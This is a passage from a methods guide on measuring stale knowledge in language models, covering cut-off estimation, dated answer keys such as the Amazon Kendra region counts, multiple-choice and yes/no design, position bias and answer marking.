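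The choice of threshold made little difference for most models, but it moved the cut-off date by up to nine months for one. Three small models recalled outcomes no better than chance, so Jia reports no cut-off for them. That is the right decision, because a model that guesses throughout shows no drop in accuracy and would appear to have knowledge up to the present.

The date when a model's knowledge ends can also differ by subject. Li and colleagues found that the knowledge of Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, reached its low level in March 2026 for market-wide prices, June for industries, and August for the economy and policy, although August is at the edge of the available months. A date measured with news or finance questions may therefore not hold for cloud limits or disease outbreaks.

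### Refusals and guesses

Pęzik and colleagues invite the model to say when it doesn't know, and score a refusal as zero. The score therefore falls whether the model knows less or is just more cautious. These two causes are hard to tell apart for Claude Sonnet 4, which declined 28.7% of the questions about events before February 2023 and 46.8% of those about events between then and December 2024. If refusals score zero, its average on the questions it did answer was 1.75 in both periods, so the whole February 2023 drop came from extra refusals. The model may have declined because it didn't know, or because its training made it wary of recent events.

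GPT-OSS-120B behaves differently. Its only drop is in September 2023, and the same calculation gives 0.77 before that month and 0.28 after it. The answers it gave got worse, which is stronger evidence that it knew less about the later period. GPT-4o's measured drop, in October 2023, matches its stated cut-off exactly, but the model declined 99% of the later questions, so the match can't rule out the kind of later knowledge that Paleka and colleagues suspected.

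To test the effect of refusals, Li and colleagues gave five models the 1,800 questions from January to September 2026 twice, once with a forced choice and once with "I don't know" as an extra option.

| Model | Correct, forced choice | Declined when allowed | Correct when allowed to decline, of all questions | Correct, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 3.5% | 98.4% |
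| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 9.5% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 10.8% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 9.8% | 57.0% |

Astra has the best score under forced choice and the worst when it may decline. A model that knew 38% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score about 54% with four options, so Astra may have given only about a tenth of the answers it knew. If it could rule out some wrong options, the share it fully knew was smaller. Counting its refusals as failures would probably put the end of its knowledge months too early. Terra, whose forced-choice score is mediocre, has by far the highest score when refusals count as errors, mostly because it declines least often.

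Forced-choice questions let the model guess, which adds noise that matters most with weak models. Picking the right figure from four is also easier than producing it, so the measured date is closer to the last month from which the model can recognise facts. The model may start to fail open-ended questions about earlier months.

### The membership test in evolveQA

Nakshatri and colleagues checked one stated cut-off date, December 2023 for Llama 3.1 8B. They used a membership test, which tries to tell whether a particular document was in a model's training text. Their version flags a document as probably seen if even the words that were hardest for the model to predict were fairly predictable. From each of the three sources, they drew 500 documents from before the cut-off and 500 from after it.

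| Source | Flagged, before the cut-off | Flagged, after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon notices | 76.9% | 50.4% |
| Azure updates | 81.0% | 70.6% |
| WHO outbreak reports | 81.8% | 63.3% |

They conclude from the gap that the model has no knowledge past its cut-off. The gap appears in all three sources, but it can't support that conclusion. If the model had seen none of the later documents, the test misclassified half to seven-tenths of them. If the test was right about some of those, the model's knowledge runs past the stated date. The test correctly sorted earlier documents from later ones 63% of the time on the Amazon notices, 59% on the WHO reports and 55% on the Azure updates, where chance is 50%.

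Cloud notices are formulaic, which probably explains many of the false alarms. A notice that a service has opened in one more region reads much like earlier notices, so a model can predict it without having seen it. The test also pools all the documents on each side of December 2023. If the model's knowledge ended in March 2023, as the news questions suggest, most of the documents in the earlier group would still predate March, and the gap would look much the same. The test covered only one of the twelve models.

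### Choosing the date and a safety margin

Paleka and colleagues advise a buffer of a few months after the stated cut-off. They are concerned with forecasting tests, where the model must not know the outcome. A staleness test needs the opposite, facts the model had every chance to learn, so its margin belongs before the cut-off. The evidence above supports a procedure like this:

1. Write down every date the developer gives, what each one covers, and the release date. The release date is a firm upper limit as long as the weights don't change afterwards and the test's instructions don't contain newer facts.
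2. Write probe questions from the same kind of source as the test, about one-off events and not about facts that replaced earlier ones. For a test on cloud services, these could be details of newly launched products. Cover at least the year before release, and go further back if the early scores are still falling.
3. Ask the probe questions with a forced choice, and again with "I don't know" allowed. If the score drops much earlier when the model may decline, caution is probably part of the reason, and the forced-choice date is the better guide.
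4. Fit the decline and take the last month of the high plateau, not the bottom of the slope. Repeat the fit on resampled questions. If the dates spread widely, take the early end of the spread. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the spread for the bottom of the slope already begins in July 2024, seven months before the stated date, so the high plateau may have ended earlier still.
5. Use that month or the developer's date for reliable knowledge, whichever is earlier, as the reference date.
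6. Leave out facts that changed between the reference date and the model's release. The model may or may not have learned them, so neither the old nor the new answer is informative.

Builders who can't run a probe, or whose model is too weak to show a decline, can instead subtract a fixed margin from the stated date. Six months would have been enough for four of the seven evolveQA models with a measured drop. Nine months would have roughly covered the other three, which are all small models (Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B). These margins are rules of thumb from a handful of models, and refusals may have exaggerated some of the gaps.

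For GPT-5.6 Sol, the finance results would put the reference date at the end of November 2025, eleven weeks before the stated cut-off. The test would then leave out facts that changed between then and the model's release on 9 July 2026, a period of more than seven months. For a source that publishes notices steadily, this could remove many questions.

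## Writing an answer key for a given date

Once a model has a reference date, a builder can write a separate answer key for each question as of that date, since the right answer can differ between dates. The key lists the answers that count as correct on that date and the earlier answers they replaced. A marker needs the earlier answers to tell an outdated reply from an invented one.

### How evolveQA builds its keys

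Nakshatri and colleagues start from the cluster of passages behind each question and treat all the documents those passages come from as possible sources of the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet again does the reading and writing, and they repeat the work for each cut-off date:

1. They discard every document published after the tested model's stated cut-off.
2. Claude reads each remaining document and decides whether it has enough evidence to answer the question. This keeps Claude from forcing an answer out of a document that only mentions the subject.
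3. Claude extracts an answer from each document that passes.
4. Claude combines these into one correct answer for that cut-off. The answers from the individual documents stay on file, so that the judge model can later recognise outdated replies.
5. They drop the question if the documents up to the cut-off give only one answer, or if the answers don't differ in substance.

### Two keys for the Kendra question

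The Kendra question asks how many AWS regions (geographic areas where Amazon runs a group of data centres) support the service. Three of Amazon's notices state a total: 4 on 3 November 2020, after Amazon added Sydney (AWS, 2020); 5 on 14 May 2021, after it added Singapore (AWS, 2021); and 7 on 17 June 2021, after it added Ohio and central Canada (AWS, 2021).

If the reference date is 31 May 2021, chosen only as an illustration, the builder discards the June notice, so 5 is correct and 4 is outdated. If it is 31 August 2023, the cut-off for Claude 3 Haiku and the earliest in evolveQA, all three notices count, so 7 is correct and 5 and 4 are outdated. For a cut-off in December 2020, only one total would exist, so the builder would drop the question.

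If a model with the May 2021 date answers 7, the answer is wrong for that date, but it suggests that the model's knowledge runs past the supposed cut-off. Builders should therefore keep later answers on a separate list.

The August 2023 key is wrong, though. AWS's *Document history for Amazon Kendra* gives the date Amazon added each region, and the count goes above 7.

| Region added | Date in the documentation | Regions in total |
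|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 November 2020 | 4 |
| Singapore | 5 May 2021 | 5 |
| Ohio | 7 June 2021 | 6 |
| Canada (Central) | 16 June 2021 | 7 |
| GovCloud (US-West) | 13 October 2021 | 8 |
| Mumbai | 14 December 2022 | 9 |
| Tokyo | 7 February 2023 | 10 |
| London | 5 June 2023 | 11 |

AWS's *Amazon Kendra endpoints and quotas*, which lists the addresses programs use to reach the service, also has 11 regions. But Nakshatri and colleagues give 4, 5 and 7 as the answers to this question, with 7 as the valid one. Every model they tested has a cut-off after the London launch, so 7 was out of date for all of them. Under that key, a model gets no credit for answering 11 but counts as current if it repeats a figure from June 2021.

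The check in step 2 probably caused the error. AWS (2021) announced the opening of the GovCloud region without giving a total and referred readers to a separate table of regions. AWS (2023) did the same for London. Because neither notice gives a total, a strict check for sufficient evidence rejects both, and the newest document that passes is more than two years old. A builder can catch this by looking at any rejected document that is newer than the current answer. Comparing the key with a running record, such as the publisher's change log, also helps.

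A smaller flaw is that the question doesn't say whether GovCloud counts. Amazon keeps GovCloud separate for the US government and its contractors, so 10 is a defensible answer. The key should accept both figures, or the question should be more specific.

### Three dates for one change

A change has a publication date, when a document announces it, and an effective date, when it becomes true. It also has a date when it becomes widely reported, which matters because a model learns from text and may not learn about the change from one short notice.

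The documentation dates are the best evidence of when Kendra opened in each region. The notices followed zero to ten days later. Ohio appears in the documentation on 7 June 2021, but the notice announcing that it was available "starting today" is dated 17 June. On 10 May 2021 the right answer was 5 according to the documentation and 4 according to the notices. Kendra opened in Tokyo on 7 February 2023, and a weekly round-up on the AWS news blog listed it on 13 February among ten regional expansions. A change like this may never be widely reported, whereas newspapers cover a new prime minister the same day.

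The effective date should decide which answer is correct, because the question is about the world, not the documents. The other two dates show whether a model could have learned the change. A ten-day gap between the dates hardly matters when the model's cut-off is uncertain by months. Laws and appointments are riskier because they are often published well before they take effect, so a builder who filters only by publication date may mark a rule as current before it is in force. The safest policy is to drop the question for any model whose reference date falls between the earliest and latest of the three dates.

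### Old rules that stay correct for their own period

Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, argue that official rules need different treatment from encyclopedia facts. An amendment is an official text that specifies what it replaces and when the change takes effect, and the earlier rule stays correct for the period it covered. Their question set, TIDE, has 3,050 question-answer pairs based on 644 Bangladeshi customs documents from 1969 to 2025.

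One question is about the value of goods that a flight crew member may bring in duty-free. The limit was 100 US dollars in 2012, 300 dollars under the rules of 2016, 2023 and 2024, and 150 dollars in 2025. For a reference date at the end of 2024, the current limit is 300 dollars, and an answer of 100 dollars is outdated. If the question is about the 2012 limit, the answer is 100 dollars for any reference date.

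Sobhani and colleagues criticise evolveQA for treating replaced values as outdated. The criticism applies to questions about a particular period. But someone who asks how many regions support Kendra, without giving a date, presumably wants the current number, so an old total is wrong. One table of values with start and end dates can provide the answers to both kinds of question.

In the customs rules, the crew allowance rose and then fell, so the builder of a key can't assume that the highest figure is the newest. A new document doesn't always change the answer either. In 2016, an order repealed a 2010 order that gave importers of industrial machinery a concession on duty above 1%, but it set the same 1% threshold again. A builder who counts every repeal as a change would wrongly label the threshold an evolving fact.

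### Superseding and additive changes

A superseding change makes the earlier answer false, as when the number of Kendra regions went from 5 to 7. An additive change adds a valid answer and leaves the earlier one true. Nakshatri and colleagues give the example of how Kendra determines which users and groups may see which documents. It can use secure tokens sent with the search, its own store of users and groups, or Amazon's company-wide directory. The documentation dates the tokens to November 2020 and the directory to October 2021, and the directory did not replace the tokens.

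The key for a superseding fact has one correct answer and a list of outdated ones, while the key for an additive fact has several correct answers, and the list grows with each later reference date. The directory was not yet a correct answer at the end of May 2021, but by August 2023 it was correct alongside the other two.

If the builder marks an additive fact as superseding, a model that correctly answers "secure tokens" counts as outdated, which inflates the outdated response rate. A multiple-choice question may also end up with two correct options, and the supposedly false half of a yes/no pair may be true. If the builder instead marks a superseding fact as additive, "5 regions" stays on the list of correct answers and a stale model looks current.

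*Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, makes a similar distinction in its prompts. The model is supposed to merge a new observation into an existing fact if it adds detail, mark the fact as superseded if the two contradict each other, and merge in doubtful cases. That default may suit an assistant that shouldn't lose details, but in an answer key it would leave old answers marked as correct. A better test for a key is whether someone who gave only the earlier answer on the reference date would be wrong. If two careful readers disagree about that, the question should be dropped.

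The wording of a question can decide whether it tests an additive or a superseding change. When Kendra opened in Singapore, it stayed available in Sydney, so "name a region where Kendra is available" gained a correct answer and kept its old ones. For "how many regions support Kendra", the new total superseded the old one. The two questions therefore need different kinds of key, even though both keys are based on the same notices.

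Nakshatri and colleagues analyse superseding facts separately, defining them as questions whose multiple-choice version includes a once-valid answer as a wrong option. Their percentages for the two OpenAI models are consistent with 450 such questions out of 849. The other 399 include the additive facts and probably some superseding ones without a usable old answer. The headline outdated response rate covers all 849 questions, so any additive fact with the wrong kind of answer key affects it.

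Some changes fit neither kind neatly. For example, medical guidance may keep a recommendation but change how strongly it applies. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found that models kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases after changes in strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% after additions. Some replies also mixed old and new guidance. The key has to specify which part of the guidance changed, or a marker will accept a reply with the right treatment but the old strength.

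### What a wrong key does to a low score

Annotators compared evolveQA's keys with up to seven source documents and with web search results, and judged 91.57% of the keys correct. A sample of 100 can't produce that percentage, but 76 out of 83 does, so they probably graded 83 keys. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 84% to 96%.

A model that knows the right answer usually loses a mark when the key is wrong. GPT-5-mini had the best score on the open-ended Amazon questions, 29.6%. If 8.4% of the keys are wrong and the model gave the true answer to all of those questions, correct keys would raise its score to at most 38%. So errors at this rate can't explain the low score.

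However, wrong keys are probably more common among the questions that models miss, because when a model's answer agrees with the key, both are usually right. If all seven wrong keys came from the half of the annotators' sample that models had missed, about one in six missed questions has a wrong key. In a test where models miss three-quarters of the questions, about 13% of all keys would then be wrong, and GPT-5-mini's ceiling would be about 42%.

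Small differences between models are less reliable. GPT-5-mini leads the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 2.7 points on the Amazon questions, which is less than either estimate of the error rate. Outdated keys, like the one for Kendra, hurt the models with the newest knowledge most.

Keys for changing facts may also contain more errors than keys for stable ones, because the builder has to find the last of several documents instead of just one. TIDE partly supports this. Two customs experts checked every pair and rated 94.89% of them correct at first, but only 92.3% of those that required combining several dated rules. They then corrected the partly right pairs and replaced the wrong ones. The evolveQA annotators did not check the control set, so some of the gap between changing and stable facts could come from errors in the keys. Checking every key by hand, as the TIDE experts did, is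 the surest way to fix this, and it is practical for a few hundred questions.

### Keys that go out of date

An answer key that was correct when written can be wrong a few years later. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this in five popular sets of factual questions. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change. They then searched the web for the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025 and compared them with the published keys. Between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive answers no longer matched.

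These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, which are a small part of each set. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of the whole set that is out of date:

| Question set | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated, of time-sensitive | Outdated, of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
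| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Even these figures are probably somewhat high. Annotators checked 105 of the web answers and found about one in ten wrong, and a wrong web answer will usually disagree with the key, which makes the key look out of date.

An outdated key penalises correct answers. SelfAware's key gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers India loses the mark. Across eight models, Jiang and colleagues found that between 7.6% and 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions had a reply that matched the web answer but not the key. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five sets. It loses at most 4.5 percentage points when all the questions in a set are counted.

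The figure for GPT-4o-mini looks too high, though. On Natural Questions, its replies matched the web answer but not the key in about 192 cases, while the web answer and the key differed in only 193. Taken literally, this means the model knew almost every fact that had changed but only about a sixth of those that hadn't. The more likely explanation is noise in the comparisons, which another language model made by judging whether two answers stated the same fact. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the web answers from the Wikipedia search results, so its own replies may have matched them more easily. The penalty is real, but these problems make its size uncertain.

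A key with a recorded reference date avoids this problem, as long as the test questions are about what was true on that date. China is still the correct answer for 2020. The keys Jiang and colleagues examined lack a date for each answer, so a reader can't tell a mistake from an outdated answer.

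## Writing each question as open-ended, multiple-choice and yes/no

Once the answer key is ready, a builder can write the three versions of each question. In evolveQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the multiple-choice question and the yes/no pair from the open-ended question and its answer. At the latest cut-off, the 922 open-ended questions have 907 multiple-choice versions and 875 yes/no pairs, so a fair comparison of formats has to use only the facts that appear in all three.

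A model that knows nothing about the subject still scores something in most formats:

| Format | What the model does | Score from random guessing | Score from always giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Produces the answer | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Multiple-choice, four options | Selects an option | 25% | 25%, if the right option is equally often in each position |
| Single yes/no question | Accepts or rejects a proposal | 50% | 50%, if half the proposals are true |
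| Yes/no pair | Accepts the right proposal and rejects the wrong one | 25% | 0% |

The multiple-choice figure depends on the number of options, which the text of the evolveQA paper doesn't give. Any published question set should include the number of options.

### Open-ended questions

An open-ended question has no answer options to clarify vague wording, so the wording must identify a single answer. For example, one evolveQA question is about Snowball Edge, a portable storage device that Amazon lends to customers for moving data. It asks for the maximum capacity for transfers over NFS, a common way of sharing files. If it didn't mention NFS, more than one figure might be right.

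Place names cause the same problem. Phan and Nguyen found that 43% of Vietnam's old wards share their name with another ward, and one name, Tân Thạnh, occurs 34 times. Their questions about old wards therefore also name the old district and province. However, mentioning an abolished district can prompt a model to give the pre-reform answer. To check whether models were copying the old province from the question, Phan and Nguyen removed it and kept only combinations of ward and district that occur once in the country. A DeepSeek model with knowledge of the reform still gave only the old province 98% of the time, so it was recalling the old province rather than copying it.

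They also asked about wards by their new names, with no abolished district in the question. On 120 names that had also existed before the reform, the DeepSeek model still gave the old province 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first for 85 to 93% of the new names, but gave only the old province for 85 to 96% of the old addresses. Whether those two models look current or stale therefore depends on whether the question uses new or old place names. Question writers who want to know whether a model has the new fact should use terms that are valid at the reference date. A separate set of questions with the old terms would show what users get when they copy an address from an old letter.

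Questions that call for a list, which Nakshatri and colleagues leave out, would be hard to grade even with a complete record. A reply that names 20 of 22 regions, for example, is not clearly current or outdated. A benchmark builder can instead ask for the total or ask about one region at a time. However, a correct total doesn't show that the model can name the regions, and asking about one region tests recognition rather than recall.

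### How much topic context to supply

Nakshatri and colleagues tested whether their questions contain enough context by adding the three labels behind each one: the entity, the concept and the attribute. For the Snowball Edge question, the entity is the device, the concept is a broad topic about deployment and software support, and the attribute is support for NFS transfers. Accuracy on open-ended questions changed as follows across the twelve models:

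| Source | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon notices | +2.7 points | +6.7 points |
| Azure updates | +3.9 points | +10.9 points |
| WHO outbreak reports | −4.7 points | +5.4 points |

The gain of almost 11 points came from the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which went from 21.3% to 32.2% on Azure. On the outbreak reports, seven models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. There are at most 169 outbreak questions, so the largest fall amounts to about eight questions and may be noise.

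Every model improved on the cloud notices, perhaps because some questions were ambiguous and the labels clarified which property was meant. In that case, some of the apparent ignorance or staleness came from the wording. Or the labels may have helped the models recall facts they already knew. A worse possibility is that the labels give information away. A language model wrote them after reading the dated passages, and one attribute is called "Offline Software Updates for Air-Gapped Snowball Edge Devices". The tested model can learn from that name that such updates exist, which may be most of the answer to a question about how the device gets its updates.

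The results can't separate these explanations, partly because Nakshatri and colleagues report the effect only for changing facts. If the labels helped just as much on the control set, the gain would have little to do with staleness. The safest course is to write a self-contained question and test it on someone who knows the subject but hasn't seen the source. If that person has to ask "which one?", the question needs another detail. Labels taken from the documents shouldn't go into the prompt unless someone has checked that they don't contain the answer.

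### Choosing the wrong options

For the multiple-choice version, Claude also receives passages on related topics. It first uses answers that were valid earlier as distractors. If there aren't enough, it writes plausible wrong answers from these passages.

This rule determines what we can learn from a wrong choice. For example, the current answer to the question of how many AWS regions support Kendra, including GovCloud, is 11 as of the reference date, 31 August 2023. Suppose a model's knowledge of Kendra stops at the June 2021 notice, so the answer it has learned is 7. The options below are made up for illustration.

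| Wrong options offered beside 11 | Likely pick | How the pick counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | 7 | Outdated |
| 14, 17 and 20 | 11, the figure closest to 7 | Current |
| 5, 7 and 14 | 7 | Outdated |

If the distractors are 14, 17 and 20, the stale model's outdated answer isn't among the options, and the model may even be marked correct. Distractors of 4, 5 and 7 reveal the outdated answer, but a model that always picks the largest figure will also be marked correct. Adding one figure above the current total, as in the last row, makes always picking the largest figure fail. The old figures also roughly date the model's knowledge, since a model that picks 5 probably has no information from after May 2021.

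The distractors also change the difficulty. On the Amazon questions, GPT-4.1-mini chose correctly 48% of the time when a once-valid answer was among the options. It scored 63% overall, which implies about 80% on the remaining questions, close to its 78% on the control set. The distractors don't explain the whole gap, because the remaining questions include facts with several valid answers, which are easier anyway. But an average over both kinds of question depends heavily on how often the builder found an old answer to use as a distractor.

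In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) built TSQA, a set of 10,063 four-option questions, to test language models they had trained on separate two-year slices of web text. They took timelines of changing facts from three existing question sets and had DeepSeek-V3 write a question for each year from 2013 to 2024. The correct option is the answer for that year, and the wrong options are answers from other years, labeled "past" or "future". If the timeline is too short to fill the options, DeepSeek-V3 adds a plausible wrong answer labeled "irrelevant". Picking a "past" option suggests an outdated answer, and picking an "irrelevant" one suggests a guess.

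Choosing an answer from a later year suggests that the model ignored the year in the question. In a test of staleness, the same kind of option could reveal that a model's knowledge extends past its supposed cut-off. It would also give a cautious test builder wrong options above the current figure, as long as someone records each option's label.

ViAdminShift has the most regular design. Every question whose answer changed offers the current answer, the answer from before the reform and the nearest new units. One question asks which province-level unit the area of Bình Dương province is in. The right answer is Ho Chi Minh City, the outdated one is Bình Dương, and the other two options are neighbouring new provinces. Since the old answer is always one of four options, the share of outdated picks is comparable across these questions.

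Keeping the number of outdated options fixed matters because a model can also pick one by guessing. A model that chooses at random among four options picks an outdated answer 25% of the time if one option is outdated, and 75% of the time if three are. In evolveQA, the number of outdated options varies with the history of the fact, so its multiple-choice errors can't be converted directly into a staleness rate. Nakshatri and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring outdated responses only on the open-ended questions.

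Even well-chosen options can include a second right answer. In the control set, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 17 questions correctly in the open-ended format but chose the wrong option in the multiple-choice version. Some of these may be real mistakes by the model, but a builder should reread any question with that pattern, because the options may be confusing or more than one may be defensible.

### The order of the options

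Models' choices also depend on an option's position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every question in a general-knowledge test under A, then B, then C, then D, and compared the scores. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B in a prompt with five worked examples. The gap between the best and worst positions was much smaller for large models, at 2.2 to 8.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 to 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4, depending on the prompt. Telling the models to think step by step, with no worked examples, reduced every gap in English to 5.1 points or less.

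The gap was larger in other languages. With the same instruction, it was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. These results come from smaller samples, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance. Vietnamese wasn't tested, so a Vietnamese set such as ViAdminShift needs its own test of the gap.

An eight-point gap between answer positions would be enough to reorder a ranking, since eleven of the twelve models scored between 60% and 68% on evolveQA's multiple-choice questions about Amazon. The gap wouldn't affect the ranking if each position held the right answer equally often. But *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions place the correct answer unevenly, with most of them favouring A in mathematics. The tendency was often stronger in larger models. A program should therefore shuffle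 the options after the model has written them. The text of the evolveQA paper doesn't mention shuffling.

A more expensive remedy is to ask every question four times and rotate the options so that each one appears once in each position. A model that always picks A then scores exactly 25%, because the right answer is at A in one rotation out of four. Rotation also shows whether the model has a settled answer. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, call the share of questions on which the chosen answer changes between rotations the flip rate. They separate it from the positional skew, which measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. Under rotation, only questions that flip can make a model's overall use of letters uneven, and the relation is exact:

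$$\text{unevenness of letters overall} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The unevenness and the skew are both standard deviations of the letters' shares. A model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.05 has an unevenness of 0.02 (0.40 × 0.05), and so does a model with a flip rate of 5% and a skew of 0.4. But 40% of the first model's answers depend on the order of the options, compared with 5% of the second's, so a single bias score doesn't show the difference that matters most here.

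Across 41 versions of open models and 12 question sets, less accurate models flipped much more often (a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate). Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options were nearly equally probable. Such near-ties are probably common with changing facts, since a model may have learned both the old answer and the new one. If so, a single pick of an old answer is weak evidence of staleness. Picking the same old answer in all four rotations is much stronger evidence, because a model guessing independently at random would pick the same option all four times in only 1 of 64 questions.

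Ok and colleagues also tested two ways to correct for order without asking the model for a new final answer. Dividing out a model's general bias toward certain letters left the flip rate almost unchanged. Combining the probabilities from one order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but partly by producing the same wrong option each time. For a staleness test, it therefore seems better to keep the four separate answers and report the flip rate alongside accuracy.

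### The yes/no pair

Yes/no questions are easy to mark but also easy to guess, so evolveQA uses them in pairs, one proposing a true answer and the other a false one. Pair accuracy counts only the pairs with both answers right. Random guessing averages 50% on single questions and 25% on pairs. A model that always says yes also scores 50% on single questions, but 0% on pairs.

The same reasoning covers a model that merely leans one way. Let *a* be the share of true proposals it accepts and *b* the share of false proposals it accepts. Then

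$$\text{single-question accuracy} = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}, \qquad \text{pair accuracy} = a(1 - b)\ \text{ if the two answers are independent.}$$

A model that can't tell true from false proposals accepts both equally often, so *a* = *b*. Its single-question accuracy is 50% however often it says yes, and its pair accuracy is *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 25%.

Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, for example, accepted about 81% of the true proposals in the control set and 63% of the false ones, for a single-question accuracy of 59%. If its answers to the two questions in a pair were independent, its pair accuracy would be about 30%. The actual average over the three sources was about 25%, the same as for coin flips. These figures imply that it said yes to both questions in about 56% of pairs and no to both in about 12%. In the remaining 7%, it rejected the true proposal and accepted the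 false one.

Gemma accepted true proposals 18 points more often than false ones, so its answers did reflect some knowledge. Pair accuracy hides this, so the two acceptance rates are worth publishing as well. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) instead uses the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where the answer is yes and one on questions where it is no. By that measure Gemma gets 37% and a model that always says yes gets 0%, but coin flips get 50%.

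Survey researchers call the habit of agreeing with any statement acquiescence. Not all models have this habit. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tried 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts and found a lean towards "no" in English. On the logic benchmark, too, some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". A lean towards "no" is a particular problem when testing knowledge of changing facts, because a model that rejects the current answer out of habit looks as if it hasn't learned it.

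Braun avoided questions of the type "don't you agree that...?" because a yes can mean either agreement or disagreement. Questions about numbers also need careful wording. The strictly correct answer to "Is Kendra available in seven regions?" is yes even if Kendra is available in eleven, so the question has to ask whether seven is the total. The evolveQA question about Amazon Connect similarly asks whether 14 days is the *maximum*.

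### Why the false proposal should be the old answer

The yes/no pair in evolveQA is a poor way to detect stale knowledge because the false proposal only has to be plausible and need not be an outdated answer. Suppose the current limit is 90 days, the previous limit was 35 and the false proposal is 14 (the 35 is made up for this example). A model that has learned only the old limit answers "no" to both 90 and 14, so it fails the pair in the same way as a model that rejects every proposal or has no information about the service.

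If the false proposal is 35, each combination of answers has a more specific reading:

| Current answer proposed | Previous answer proposed | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model holds the current fact |
| No | Yes | The model holds the outdated fact |
| Yes | Yes | The model leans towards yes, or holds both without ranking them |
| No | No | The model leans towards no, or believes some third answer |

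Random guessing would still accept the old figure and reject the current one in about a quarter of pairs, so the share of pairs with this pattern matters more than any single pair. A third question with a figure that was never correct would help. If a model accepts the old figure but rejects the invented one, a habit of agreeing can't fully explain its answers.

The design works only for superseding changes. For additive changes, the false proposal has to be something that was never true, so the pair measures only whether the model's knowledge is firm.

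### ChroKnowledge: the same three tasks with a year in each question

A different design comes from Park, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *CHROKNOWLEDGE*, who wanted to follow a fact from year to year. Their set covers office-holders and sports teams from Wikidata, medical terms and United States regulations, and most of its questions come from a bare template with no sentence for a language model to write. For Donald Tusk in 2020, the three formats are:

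- **Generation:** the model completes the line "In 2020, Donald Tusk, position held", after four worked examples in the same style.
- **Multiple-choice:** the model gets the question of which office he held in 2020, with four options: President of the European Commission, President of Poland, Chancellor of Germany and chairperson.
- **True/false:** the model judges one statement, that in 2020 he held the position of Prime Minister of Poland.

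The template makes the formats easy to produce in bulk, and the year in the question makes the reference date clear. But "position held" is vague for a politician with several roles. Anyone who knows that Tusk never held the first three offices can also find the answer by elimination. "Chairperson" is the only option without a country or an institution attached, and a model could choose it for that reason alone.

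None of the wrong options was ever true of Tusk, so choosing one can't reveal an outdated answer. The true/false statement can reveal one, because he had been prime minister until 2014. The list has no outdated options because Park and colleagues give a language model the known answers and ask for three incorrect ones. In one of their examples, the model is given six teams that the footballer Yann M'Vila played for and proposes three others, so his former clubs can't appear. This is the reverse of evolveQA's rule. It suits a test of whether a model can place a person in the right group of jobs or clubs, but it is the wrong choice for measuring staleness.

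A model asked for incorrect answers may still give correct ones. In Park and colleagues' questions on common-sense knowledge, about one in five sets of distractors was likely to include a correct option. They had GPT-4o try each question and mark every option it thought correct. If it marked more than one, the program requested replacements. The same check would suit questions about changing facts, with the answer key in the prompt so that the checking model doesn't rely on its own stale knowledge.

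Park and colleagues also make guessing harder by asking each question with five different sets of worked examples and counting a fact as correct only if all five answers are right. Independent guesses would pass about 0.1% of the time with four options and 3% of the time with true/false. A model that calls every statement true still passes on every true statement, because ChroKnowledge doesn't also test it on a false statement about the same fact.

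## Marking answers as current, outdated or wrong

A program can mark multiple-choice and yes/no answers by comparing letters or words. Open-ended answers are harder to mark because the marker has to work out what the answer claims, and then whether that claim is true at the reference date, was true earlier, or was never true.

### Why exact matching fails

Exact matching accepts a reply only if it matches the answer key character for character. If the key is "90 days", exact matching rejects "about three months" and any full sentence that contains the right figure. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of the key "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which would not match replies such as "the FBI" and "F.B.I.".

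*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared several ways of marking with human judgements of answers from eight models. Exact matching and F1, which measures word overlap with the key, followed the human judgements less closely than any of three judge models did. None of the sampled answers from Llama 3.1 70B matched the key exactly, so the model would have scored zero by that method.

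A looser rule, such as searching the reply for the right answer, can mark an outdated reply as current. "It was 7 regions and is now 11" and "It was never 11, it's still 7" both contain the old total and the new one, but only the first gives the new total as current.

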